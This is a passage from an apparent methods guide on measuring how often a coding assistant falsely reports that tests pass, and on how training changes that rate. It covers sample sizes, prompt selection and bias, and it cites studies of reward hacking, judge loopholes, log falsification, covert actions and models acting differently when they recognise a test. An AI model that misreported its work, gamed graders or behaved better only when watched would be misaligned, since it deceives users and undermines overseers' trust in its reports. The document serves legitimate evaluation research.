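where the sum runs over all candidate pronouns p. If their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and p* is the likeliest, δ is 0.4. It can be larger, because the probability method also takes account of the words after the blank, which the sampler hasn't yet written. For the coding assistant, those words might be "and all 14 tests pass", which the assistant might never have reached by itself.

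The two methods agreed more when the templates came from the models' own text. On one dataset of hand-written templates, the correlation between the methods' verdicts was between about −0.05 and 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. On a dataset whose templates came from the models' own continuations, it was between 0.40 and 0.76. This supports drawing exemplars from the model, but the comparison somewhat favours the second dataset because each template reuses text from the continuation under comparison. The low correlations are also partly due to the rarity of one of the two verdicts.

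The probability method in this study forces a choice between near-identical sentences at one checkpoint, whereas exemplar scoring tracks a text's probability across checkpoints. The 20.2% figure therefore shouldn't be read as an error rate for exemplar scoring.

Sampling also had problems. When two of the researchers labelled 2,400 continuations by hand, they found wrong pronouns later in the text that the automatic check had missed, and pronouns that referred to someone else. Some models avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name, which the check counted as correct. Other models called a person "a girl" with no basis in the prompt. A classifier that looks only for the phrase "tests pass" could similarly miss a false claim in a results table.

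### What tests of unlearning measures found

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular information from a model. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested measures of unlearning on 30 versions of Llama-3.2 1B that had learned a set of facts about fictitious authors and 30 that had not. A measure's *faithfulness* is the chance that it scores a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so guessing gives 0.5. They also tested the measures' robustness by compressing the models to lower numerical precision and retraining them on the removed facts.

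Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the test with a different formula for robustness. In both tests, the overall score combines faithfulness and robustness.

| Measure | Faithfulness, 2025 | Overall, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact answer | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Probability of paraphrased answers | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
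| Word overlap of generated answers (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Paraphrased answers separated the two groups less well than the exact answer did, so adding paraphrases to a score doesn't automatically improve it. Scoring generated answers doesn't guarantee an improvement either. ROUGE counts the words a generated answer shares with a reference answer, and Dorna and colleagues point out that a model can score well by matching words unrelated to the fact. The benchmark's paraphrased version of ROUGE did better, with a faithfulness of 0.89 in 2025 and 0.83 in 2026.

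Fixed-string scores such as exact memorisation and extraction strength did well here. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. Extraction strength measures how little of the answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. Extraction strength had the best overall score of the twelve measures in 2025 and the third best of twenty in 2026.

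Such scores suit this task because a fact about an author has a short answer with few wordings, and the test is meant to detect any information still in the model, even if it no longer appears unprompted. The developer of the coding assistant instead needs to know how often the assistant makes a claim that it could phrase in many ways. Extraction strength would be a reasonable way to check whether a model still holds a leaked password, but a poor way to measure how often it makes false test reports.

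The change of formula also affected the rankings. The 2025 version lowered a measure's robustness score only when knowledge seemed to return. Lee, Kim and Jo objected that compression can damage a model's writing, which can lower its ROUGE score even if the model has kept the facts. Their version penalises changes in both directions. ROUGE's compression score still stayed at 0.93, and its overall score fell mainly because its retraining score dropped from 0.48 to 0.20. The set of unlearned models had also changed.

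The rankings changed again for models that process images and text. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found that two word-overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L, had the best overall scores, at 0.950 and 0.921, against 0.887 for answer probability. Answer probability was slightly more faithful, at 0.924, against 0.910 for BLEU and 0.870 for ROUGE-L. They caution that the overlap measures may depend on how closely the generated answers match the reference's wording.

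Measures of likelihood and output can also give different results when training isn't meant to remove a behaviour. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) trained several models to answer in Nepali written with Latin letters. Llama-3.2-3B gave the reference answers a higher likelihood than Qwen2.5-3B did in every training run, but the two models' generated answers were equally close to the references.

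The best measure in the 2026 test, with a faithfulness of 0.97, uses the log-probability of a fixed answer. Lee, Kim and Jo copy internal states from the unlearned model into one that stores the facts, then measure how much less likely the answer becomes. They score only the words that carry the fact, because a model can predict the surrounding phrases without storing the fact. A developer who scores exemplars can similarly report the change in log-probability for the words claiming that the test was run, separately from the change for the rest of the report.

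## Choosing the evaluation prompts

The same checkpoint might make false claims about tests in 2% of rollouts on ordinary requests and in 55% on requests written to elicit them. Both figures can be correct because they are rates for different sets of prompts, so the developer has to choose prompts that suit the question they want to answer.

### Four sources of prompts

| Source | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
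|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Did the update work where the developer applied it? | Whether the change extends to other requests |
| Held-out prompts of the same kind | Did the change generalise? | Whether these requests resemble real use |
| Real use | Will users notice a difference? | Rare but serious failures |
| Prompts written to provoke the behaviour | Does the model still do it under pressure? | How often this happens in practice |

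If false claims are as common on the training prompts as they were before training, the penalty has not taken effect, and it is too early to ask about generalisation. If they have become rarer on the training prompts but not on held-out ones, the assistant has learned something specific to those tasks. The held-out prompts should come from different code repositories, because two requests about the same date-parsing module are nearly duplicates.

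The developer should report the four rates separately. Here is an invented result with 250 prompts from each source:

| Source | Starting rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 30% | 3% |
| Held-out prompts | 28% | 12% |
| Real use | 2% | 2% |
| Provoking prompts | 60% | 55% |
| All 1,000 pooled | 30% | 18% |

The pooled rate has fallen by 40%, but users would see no change. The rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If the developer added 250 more provoking prompts with the same 55% rate, the later figure would rise from 18% to 25.4% without any change in the model.

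### Starting rate and opportunity

A prompt whose rate starts at 0% can't show a fall, and one that starts near 100% may not show one for a long time. Suppose training lowers the log-odds of a false claim by 1 on every prompt:

| Starting rate | Later rate | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.06 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 11.6 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 |

The change is easiest to detect on prompts in the middle of the range. On the last prompt, honest reports have become 2.7 times as common, but they were so rare to begin with that the count of false claims barely changes. The behaviour may also change slowly on training prompts with a high rate. At a rate of 95%, all eight rollouts make the false claim in about two thirds of groups, and in those groups the penalty contributes nothing to the update. Some prompts that start at 0% are still worth keeping,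 because they can be used to check whether the behaviour has spread.

Some prompts have a 0% behaviour rate only because the assistant has no opportunity to misbehave. If the test suite takes two seconds, the assistant will probably run it, and its report will be true. A better prompt has a slow test suite or a missing dependency, so the assistant can finish the edit without running the tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes an "Impossible Coding Task" that goes further. An agent receives a software task that can't be done and may submit a pull request that falsely claims success.

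The developer can separate opportunity from dishonesty by splitting the rate in two:

P(false claim) = P(no test run) × P(claims a test run | no test run)

Suppose the share of runs in which the assistant doesn't run the tests falls from 40% to 10%, but in half of those runs it still says that it has. The overall rate of false claims falls from 20% to 5% because the assistant runs the tests more often. On prompts where the test command is broken, the rate would probably still be about 50%.

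### The selection trap

A prompt with a starting rate of 0% can't show a fall, so a developer might sample the starting checkpoint and keep only the prompts that produced a false claim. If the developer reuses those samples as the baseline, the rate will seem to fall even without training.

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 prompts 10 times each, and the model makes a false claim 5% of the time on every prompt. The chance that a prompt produces at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so if the developer keeps only the prompts that did, about 401 remain. The 10,000 rollouts contain about 500 false claims, all on the kept prompts, so the measured rate on those prompts is 500 / 4,010, or 12.5%. In fresh samples from the same checkpoint, the rate returns to 5%, an apparent fall of 60%.

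A stricter filter makes this worse. If the developer keeps only prompts with at least two false claims, about 86 remain, with a measured rate of 21.5% and an apparent fall of 77%. For the 599 prompts that the first filter rejected, the measured rate instead rises from zero to 5% on the next sample, as if training had taught the assistant to make false claims on them.

The apparent fall is smaller when prompts differ in their true rates. Suppose 900 prompts have a true rate of 1% and 100 have a rate of 41%, so the average is again 5%. The same filter keeps nearly all of the high-rate prompts and about 86 of the others. The kept prompts have a measured rate of 26.9% and a true rate of 22.4%, so the apparent fall is only 17%. The filter is useful here because it finds most of the high-rate prompts.

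The remedy is to draw a fresh baseline sample from the starting checkpoint after choosing the prompts, and to exclude the samples used for selection from the comparison. Exemplar scores don't have this problem, because the same text gets the same score each time under the same checkpoint, apart from engine noise.

Even with a fresh baseline for the chosen prompts, the developer also needs a set of unfiltered prompts, because training could reduce false claims where the starting checkpoint failed while making them more common elsewhere. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much this matters. It includes results for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of evaluations made up of real user prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor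 of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5-series model to the next, these prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a uniform sample of user conversations on the same categories. The selected prompts may have been tied too closely to the weaknesses of earlier models, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

### Harmless rewrites of a request

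Even a small change to a prompt can greatly change how often a model produces the penalised behaviour. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how often three models would give a harmful answer. Rewording a request often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. For example, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia in roughly one in a million samples, but one rewording raised the rate to 19%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective rewording raised the rate from about one in eight million to 28%.

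These are the highest of 25 estimates, so they show the range of possible rates rather than the effect of a typical rewording. Picking the highest estimate also favours overestimates, as in the selection trap. But when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, they got harmful answers sooner, which suggests that most of the effect is real. Coding requests may be less sensitive to wording, because these models were trained to refuse harmful requests and a small rewording might change whether they refuse.

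The developer could still write several versions of each request and average their rates. All versions of a request should go on the same side of the split between training and held-out prompts, or the held-out set will mostly test new wordings of familiar tasks. The same caution applies to a forecast by Angell and colleagues. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation group and the other 70% to a group that stood in for deployment, then used the evaluation group to predict the worst rates in the deployment group. The predictions were good, but if they split individual rewordings, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both groups.

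### Forecasting the worst prompts

An average rate of 2% over 250 prompts could mean that every prompt produces a false claim 2% of the time, or that five prompts always produce one and the rest never do. In the second case, users whose projects resemble those in the five prompts will get a false claim every time, and a small evaluation set may not include any projects of that kind.

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast the highest rate among many prompts from a much smaller number. It works in four steps.

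1. Measure the behaviour rate p of each prompt in the small set.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a rate.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the logarithm of S becomes nearly linear in the score far enough into the tail. The value of −log p for the worst prompt then shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a rate of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 1%. The corresponding values of −log p are 6.91 and 4.61, so each tenfold increase multiplies −log p by two thirds. This gives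 3.07 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, a forecast rate of 4.6%, and 2.05 for the worst of 100,000, a forecast rate of 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

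Those tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In the smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's rate would exceed 50%.

The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the small set. It also depends heavily on the ten prompts with the highest measured rates, and with few samples per prompt, some of those rates may be high by chance. If 250 prompts all have a true rate of 5% and the developer draws 16 rollouts from each, about two of them will show a rate of 25% or more. The developer should draw new rollouts from the top ten prompts before fitting the line.

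### A working design: 250 prompts, 16 samples each

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a design that the developer could copy. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They wanted to predict which of 14 such loopholes the model would exploit first.

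Lyu and colleagues sampled the model eight times on each of 21,845 problems. They put problems it solved once or twice in a hard pool and those it solved five to seven times in an easy pool. The loopholes were too rare to study in the original model, so they added examples of them to its fine-tuning data in known amounts. Before reinforcement learning began, they drew 16 new samples on each of 250 problems per pool, or 4,000 samples per pool, and counted how often each loophole appeared. They estimated each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the count and N is the number of samples, so that a loophole that never appeared still got a nonzero rate.

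The researchers multiplied each loophole's rate by the judge's chance of accepting that answer, and recorded the resulting prediction before training. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited any loophole, the one with the highest product became established first. These 12 were among the 21 runs with planted loopholes on the hard pool. The model exploited no loopholes in the 12 such runs on the easy pool, so a single figure for all 33 runs would have hidden the difference between the pools.

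Drawing new samples also avoided selection bias, because the rates behind the predictions came only from those samples. The eight screening samples per problem were used to sort the problems and to show how rare the loopholes were in the original model, with 19 cases in 174,760 responses.

The equivalent for the coding assistant is 250 prompts from each of the four sources with 16 rollouts per prompt, or 16,000 rollouts per checkpoint. This takes a lot of compute because each rollout involves editing and running code. The developer could run the full design only on the starting and final checkpoints and use fewer rollouts for those in between. Sixteen rollouts per prompt are enough to show whether a few prompts cause most of the false claims. For estimating only the average rate, more prompts with fewer rollouts each would usually be better.

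### Prompts from real use

Williams and colleagues used the same approach as the GPT-5.6 comparison described earlier, in which a new model writes the next response in past ChatGPT conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

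The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a behaviour much like the false test report, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues regenerated responses to GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared them with the originals. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product. Using older conversations mattered less, and without the environment differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

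A stored conversation with the coding assistant doesn't contain the repository, the installed packages or the test results. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then had another model try to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

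Developers without their own traffic can use public conversations, but these suit coding agents poorly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) regenerated responses to about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates of misaligned behaviour were within roughly a factor of three of ChatGPT's actual rates. For six categories tied to agentic work, including misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories.

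Real traffic is also a poor way to find very rare failures, which is the main reason to keep the prompts that provoke them. OpenAI recommends targeted evaluations for severe but uncommon risks.

### When the model recognises a test

Prompts that provoke the behaviour often look artificial. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They asked twelve models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

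Williams and colleagues found a starker contrast in how GPT-5.2 classified transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The share of regenerated real conversations it labelled as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

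When a developer compares checkpoints, the main danger is that the model's rate of recognising tests changes during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of responses in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training used those evaluations. Suppose the coding assistant makes false claims in 20% of rollouts when it doesn't recognise a test and in 5% when it does. The same rise in recognition would cut the measured rate of false claims from 19.7% to 16.9% without making the assistant more honest with users.

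A large fall can be ambiguous for the same reason. In one scenario that tempted o3 to falsify logs, misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of this training and release. Reasoning about grading or oversight also dropped, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had better reasons for behaving well or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about being checked. OpenAI gave a similar warning about training meant to reduce scheming. That training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests.

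It is unclear how much models usually change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most. But removing a remark may not remove the recognition behind it. The same paper cites evidence that knowledge of evaluations may make models act more safely even when they never mention a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, by altering its internal activations, made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to elicit them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined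 to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

The developer can check for signs that the model recognises the prompts as tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model's outputs mention being tested on safety evaluations and on real prompts. The rates were similar for Beam except on its jailbreak evaluation, though the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. For the coding assistant, the developer should make this comparison at both the starting and late checkpoints. If mentions of testing have become much more common on the provoking prompts, a fall in false claims there is weak evidence that training has made them less likely.

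Provoking prompts are likely to look more natural if the developer builds them from real sessions, for example by taking a user's request and making the test command fail. The sessions should preferably come from the same family of models as the one being tested. Li and colleagues found that transcripts from some models looked more like real use than others, whichever model was judging, and that regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference.

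## How many samples a change of a given size needs

If a checkpoint makes a false claim with probability p, the rate measured from n independent rollouts has a standard error of

√[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the measured rate. With p = 20% and 900 rollouts, it is 1.3 percentage points, so a second batch from the same checkpoint could easily come out at 18.5% or 21.5%. The difference between two checkpoints' rates includes the random error of both. If the later rate is 15%, again from 900 rollouts, the difference has a standard error of √[(0.16 + 0.1275)/900], or 1.8 percentage points.

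### The formula for two rates

To turn this into a sample size, the developer has to choose how often to tolerate two kinds of mistake. The *significance level* is the chance of reporting a change when the rates are the same. The *power* is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size. *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons by Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), gives 5% and 80% as conventional choices.

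At the 5% level, the developer announces a change only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

n per checkpoint = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

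where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

| Change in the behaviour rate | Rollouts per checkpoint | Expected false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | about 900 | 180 and 135 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 2% to 1.8% | about 73,000 | 1,460 and 1,310 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

The size of the difference matters most because the formula squares it. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size, as Hickey and colleagues point out. For rare behaviours, the number of false claims is a better guide than the number of rollouts. Detecting a halving of the rate takes about 47 false claims at the starting checkpoint, whether the starting rate is 2% or 0.1%, so the developer needs roughly 47/p rollouts, where p is the starting rate.

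Other fields use the same formula, usually for larger differences. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* needed only 97 samples per group because it compared expected quality-test failure rates of 12.3% and 28.2% for medicines from two kinds of supplier. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives a multiplier of 10.5 for 90% power, instead of 7.85, so reaching that power takes a third more rollouts.

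The formula uses the rates measured with the classifier. With the imperfect classifier described earlier, a true fall from 2% to 1% appears as a fall from 2.78% to 1.89%, and detecting it takes about 4,500 rollouts per checkpoint instead of 2,300.

### Rollouts of one prompt are not independent evidence

These figures assume that every rollout comes from its own randomly chosen prompt. Drawing 3,200 rollouts from a single prompt would give a precise estimate of the rate on that prompt but almost no information about the rate on others.

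For m prompts with k rollouts each, the variance of the measured average (the square of its standard error) has two parts:

variance = (between-prompt variance)/m + (mean within-prompt variance)/(mk)

The first part comes from which prompts happened to be in the set, and the second from the randomness of sampling completions. Miller (2024) derives the same split for language-model benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

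Suppose the developer has 200 prompts with 16 rollouts each, the average rate is 2%, and the true rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points. That would be the case if about one prompt in seven had a rate of 14.5% and the others never produced a false claim. The between-prompt variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The mean within-prompt variance is 0.02 × 0.98 − 0.0025 = 0.0171. The total is

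0.0025/200 + 0.0171/3,200 = 0.0000178

and its square root is 0.42 points. The simple formula for 3,200 independent rollouts gives 0.25 points, which is far too optimistic. These rollouts are worth only about 1,100 independent ones.

Miller recommends averaging the results for each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of prompts. The resulting standard error accounts for both variances, so the developer doesn't need to know either one.

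The smaller figure is roughly right if the developer only wants to know the average rate on these 200 prompts, as with a fixed set of regression tests. The first part of the variance then disappears, and the standard error is 0.23 points. But the developer can't use that result to draw conclusions about requests outside the set.

Prompts can also resemble one another. If ten requests about one repository share a broken test command, either all ten provoke false claims or none do. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten came from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

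Software tasks from one repository were less alike than variants of one maths template. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The repository could affect false claims about tests more than it affects success at a task, because it determines whether the tests are easy to run.

Two repositories are too few to estimate how much repositories differ. Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole repositories, and with two repositories these intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the differences from earlier results worked better. The results of ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase in spread to within 3% when the tasks came from two, four or eight repositories. The developer could similarly use the starting checkpoint's results across many repositories to plan a smaller evaluation of later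 checkpoints.

### When to add prompts and when to add rollouts

For a fixed number of rollouts, more prompts always give a more precise average, or at least an equally precise one. Here are four ways to divide 3,200 rollouts in the same example:

| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 0.25 points |
| 800 | 4 | 0.29 points |
| 200 | 16 | 0.42 points |
| 50 | 64 | 0.74 points |

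Extra rollouts on the same 200 prompts soon stop helping much. Doubling the rollouts from 16 to 32 per prompt lowers the standard error from 0.42 to 0.39 points, and adding more can't lower it below 0.35. Doubling the number of prompts to 400 instead, with 16 rollouts each, lowers it to 0.30.

New prompts may cost more than new rollouts, though, since someone has to find a repository, install it and check that the task works. If preparing a prompt costs c times as much as one rollout, the most efficient number of rollouts per prompt is

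k = √(c × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)

In the example, the ratio of the variances is 6.8. The best number of rollouts per prompt is about eight if a prompt takes as many resources as ten rollouts, and two or three if it takes as many as one rollout.

The developer can estimate the variances from a small pilot with at least two rollouts per prompt. Measured rates vary more between prompts than the true rates do, so the developer has to subtract the variance that sampling adds. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the standard deviation of the measured rates here would be 6.0 points, compared with 5 for the true rates.

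Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between prompts. For example, if a test has two possible answers and the true rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, greedy decoding turns each rate into 0 or 1, which triples the between-prompt variance.

### Using the same prompts at both checkpoints

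If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, a set that happens to contain many difficult prompts raises both rates, and much of that effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The developer computes the change in rate for each prompt, then applies Miller's method to those changes.

Suppose training halves the rate on every prompt, so the average falls from 2% to 1%. With a different set of 200 prompts at each checkpoint and 16 rollouts per prompt, the difference has a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, and the power to detect the fall is about 53%. Using the same 200 prompts at both checkpoints reduces the standard error to 0.34 percentage points and raises the power to about 84%.

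Miller gives the corresponding sample-size formula. If ω² is the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the mean within-prompt variances at the two checkpoints, then

number of prompts = 7.85 × [ω² + σ₁²/k + σ₂²/k] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the example, about 180 prompts shared by both checkpoints give 80% power, compared with about 375 per checkpoint if each gets different prompts. The reduction is smaller when training affects prompts unevenly, because ω² is then larger.

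By the same formula, the earlier design of 250 prompts and 16 rollouts would reliably detect a fall from 2% on prompts like these only if the fall were at least about 0.8 percentage points, to 1.2% or lower. It would probably miss a fall to 1.8%.

Pairing also makes extra rollouts more useful, because once the differences between prompts have largely cancelled, most of the remaining error comes from sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares many pairs of models and finds that this is typical. In the example, doubling the rollouts per prompt lowers the standard error of the change from 0.34 to 0.27 points, which is not much worse than the 0.24 from doubling the prompts.

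The developer can also give both checkpoints the same random numbers. A common way to sample a token is to add a random number to each candidate's log-probability and choose the highest total. If both checkpoints use the same random numbers at each position, they choose the same token whenever their probabilities are the same, so chance contributes less to the difference between their measured behaviour rates. Sharing the numbers doesn't bias the estimate of either rate.

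Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested coupled generation on multiple-choice questions. It cut the number of samples needed for a given accuracy by 40% when they compared two Llama models of different sizes. The saving reached 75% for very similar models, which makes the method promising for neighbouring checkpoints, but there was almost no saving for very different models. The saving may also be smaller for a long coding session, because the two rollouts can diverge after the first different token or command.

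### Small counts

The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when there are few false claims. When there are none, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though the developer can't be certain that the behaviour never happens.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true success rates were evenly spread between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions.

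A few thousand rollouts can still be too few to measure a rare behaviour. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 rollouts contain no false claims, in which case the zero-width interval around 0% excludes the true rate.

The Wilson interval and the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval both avoid this problem. For three false claims in 1,000 rollouts, they compare as follows:

| Method | 95% interval |
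|---|---|
| Usual formula | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| Wilson | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Exact | 0.06% to 0.87% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. Standard statistical software computes all of them.

Seeing no false claims in n rollouts puts an upper limit on the rate. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. With no false claims in 3,000 rollouts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This limit applies to new requests only if the rollouts came from 3,000 different prompts. If one request in 20 always provoked a false claim, a set of ten prompts would miss all such requests 60% of the time, however many rollouts the developer drew from each prompt.

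A count of zero also doesn't necessarily show that the rate has fallen. If the starting checkpoint made five false claims in 3,000 rollouts and the later one made none in 3,000, an exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 6%. The starting checkpoint would need to have made at least six for the drop to be significant at the 5% level.

None of these simple intervals is adequate when prompts come in groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The formulas above are good enough for planning, but the final report on a rare behaviour should use an interval suited to the count and the grouping.

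### Checking many checkpoints

Testing every checkpoint raises the chance of a false alarm. If the behaviour rate hasn't changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one. Tests that compare 20 checkpoints with the same starting sample aren't independent, so the exact chance differs, but it is still well above 5%.

The simplest protection is to choose one comparison before training starts, usually between the starting and final checkpoints, and treat the rest as exploratory. If every comparison matters, the developer can divide the 5% significance level among them. With 20 comparisons, each gets 0.25%, and keeping the same power takes about 1.9 times as many rollouts. The Holm correction, which Lyu and colleagues applied to their five main tests, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the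 next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

Lyu and colleagues used a different rule to monitor the model during training. They evaluated 200 responses every ten steps and recorded that the model had started to exploit a loophole only if the exploitation rate was at least five points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. This rule worked for loopholes that started at a few per cent or less. If the coding assistant's rate started at 20%, the difference between two samples of 200 would have a standard error of 4 points, and a rise of at least five points would appear by chance in about one comparison in ten.

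Requiring two high readings in a row also gives less protection than it seems, because both are compared with the same starting measurement. If that measurement was too low, every later checkpoint will look worse by comparison. It is therefore worth running extra rollouts on the starting checkpoint.

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate is misleading for the same reason as picking prompts by their results. Suppose the true rate is 2% at all 20 checkpoints and the developer measures each with 1,000 rollouts. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 1.2%, but fresh rollouts from that checkpoint would show that it is no better than the others.

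### Variation between training runs

Enough rollouts can establish that one checkpoint makes fewer false claims than another, but not that the penalty would have the same effect if the developer trained the model again. The prompt order and the sampled rollouts vary by chance between training runs, and both affect every later update.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured this kind of variation in *SimHack*. They trained small Qwen models in 325 runs, using 33 combinations of settings, on programming problems with loopholes that let a model earn full reward without solving the problem. They recorded the step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited a loophole.

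Eight combinations of settings were each run ten times, with only the random seed changed. When each set of ten runs was repeatedly split into two groups of five, the median step at which exploitation took over differed between the groups by 23.5% on average. For the settings that put the most exploitable problems last, the difference was 44.5%. A developer with five runs for each of two penalties could therefore see the behaviour take hold a fifth later under one than the other, even if both worked equally well.

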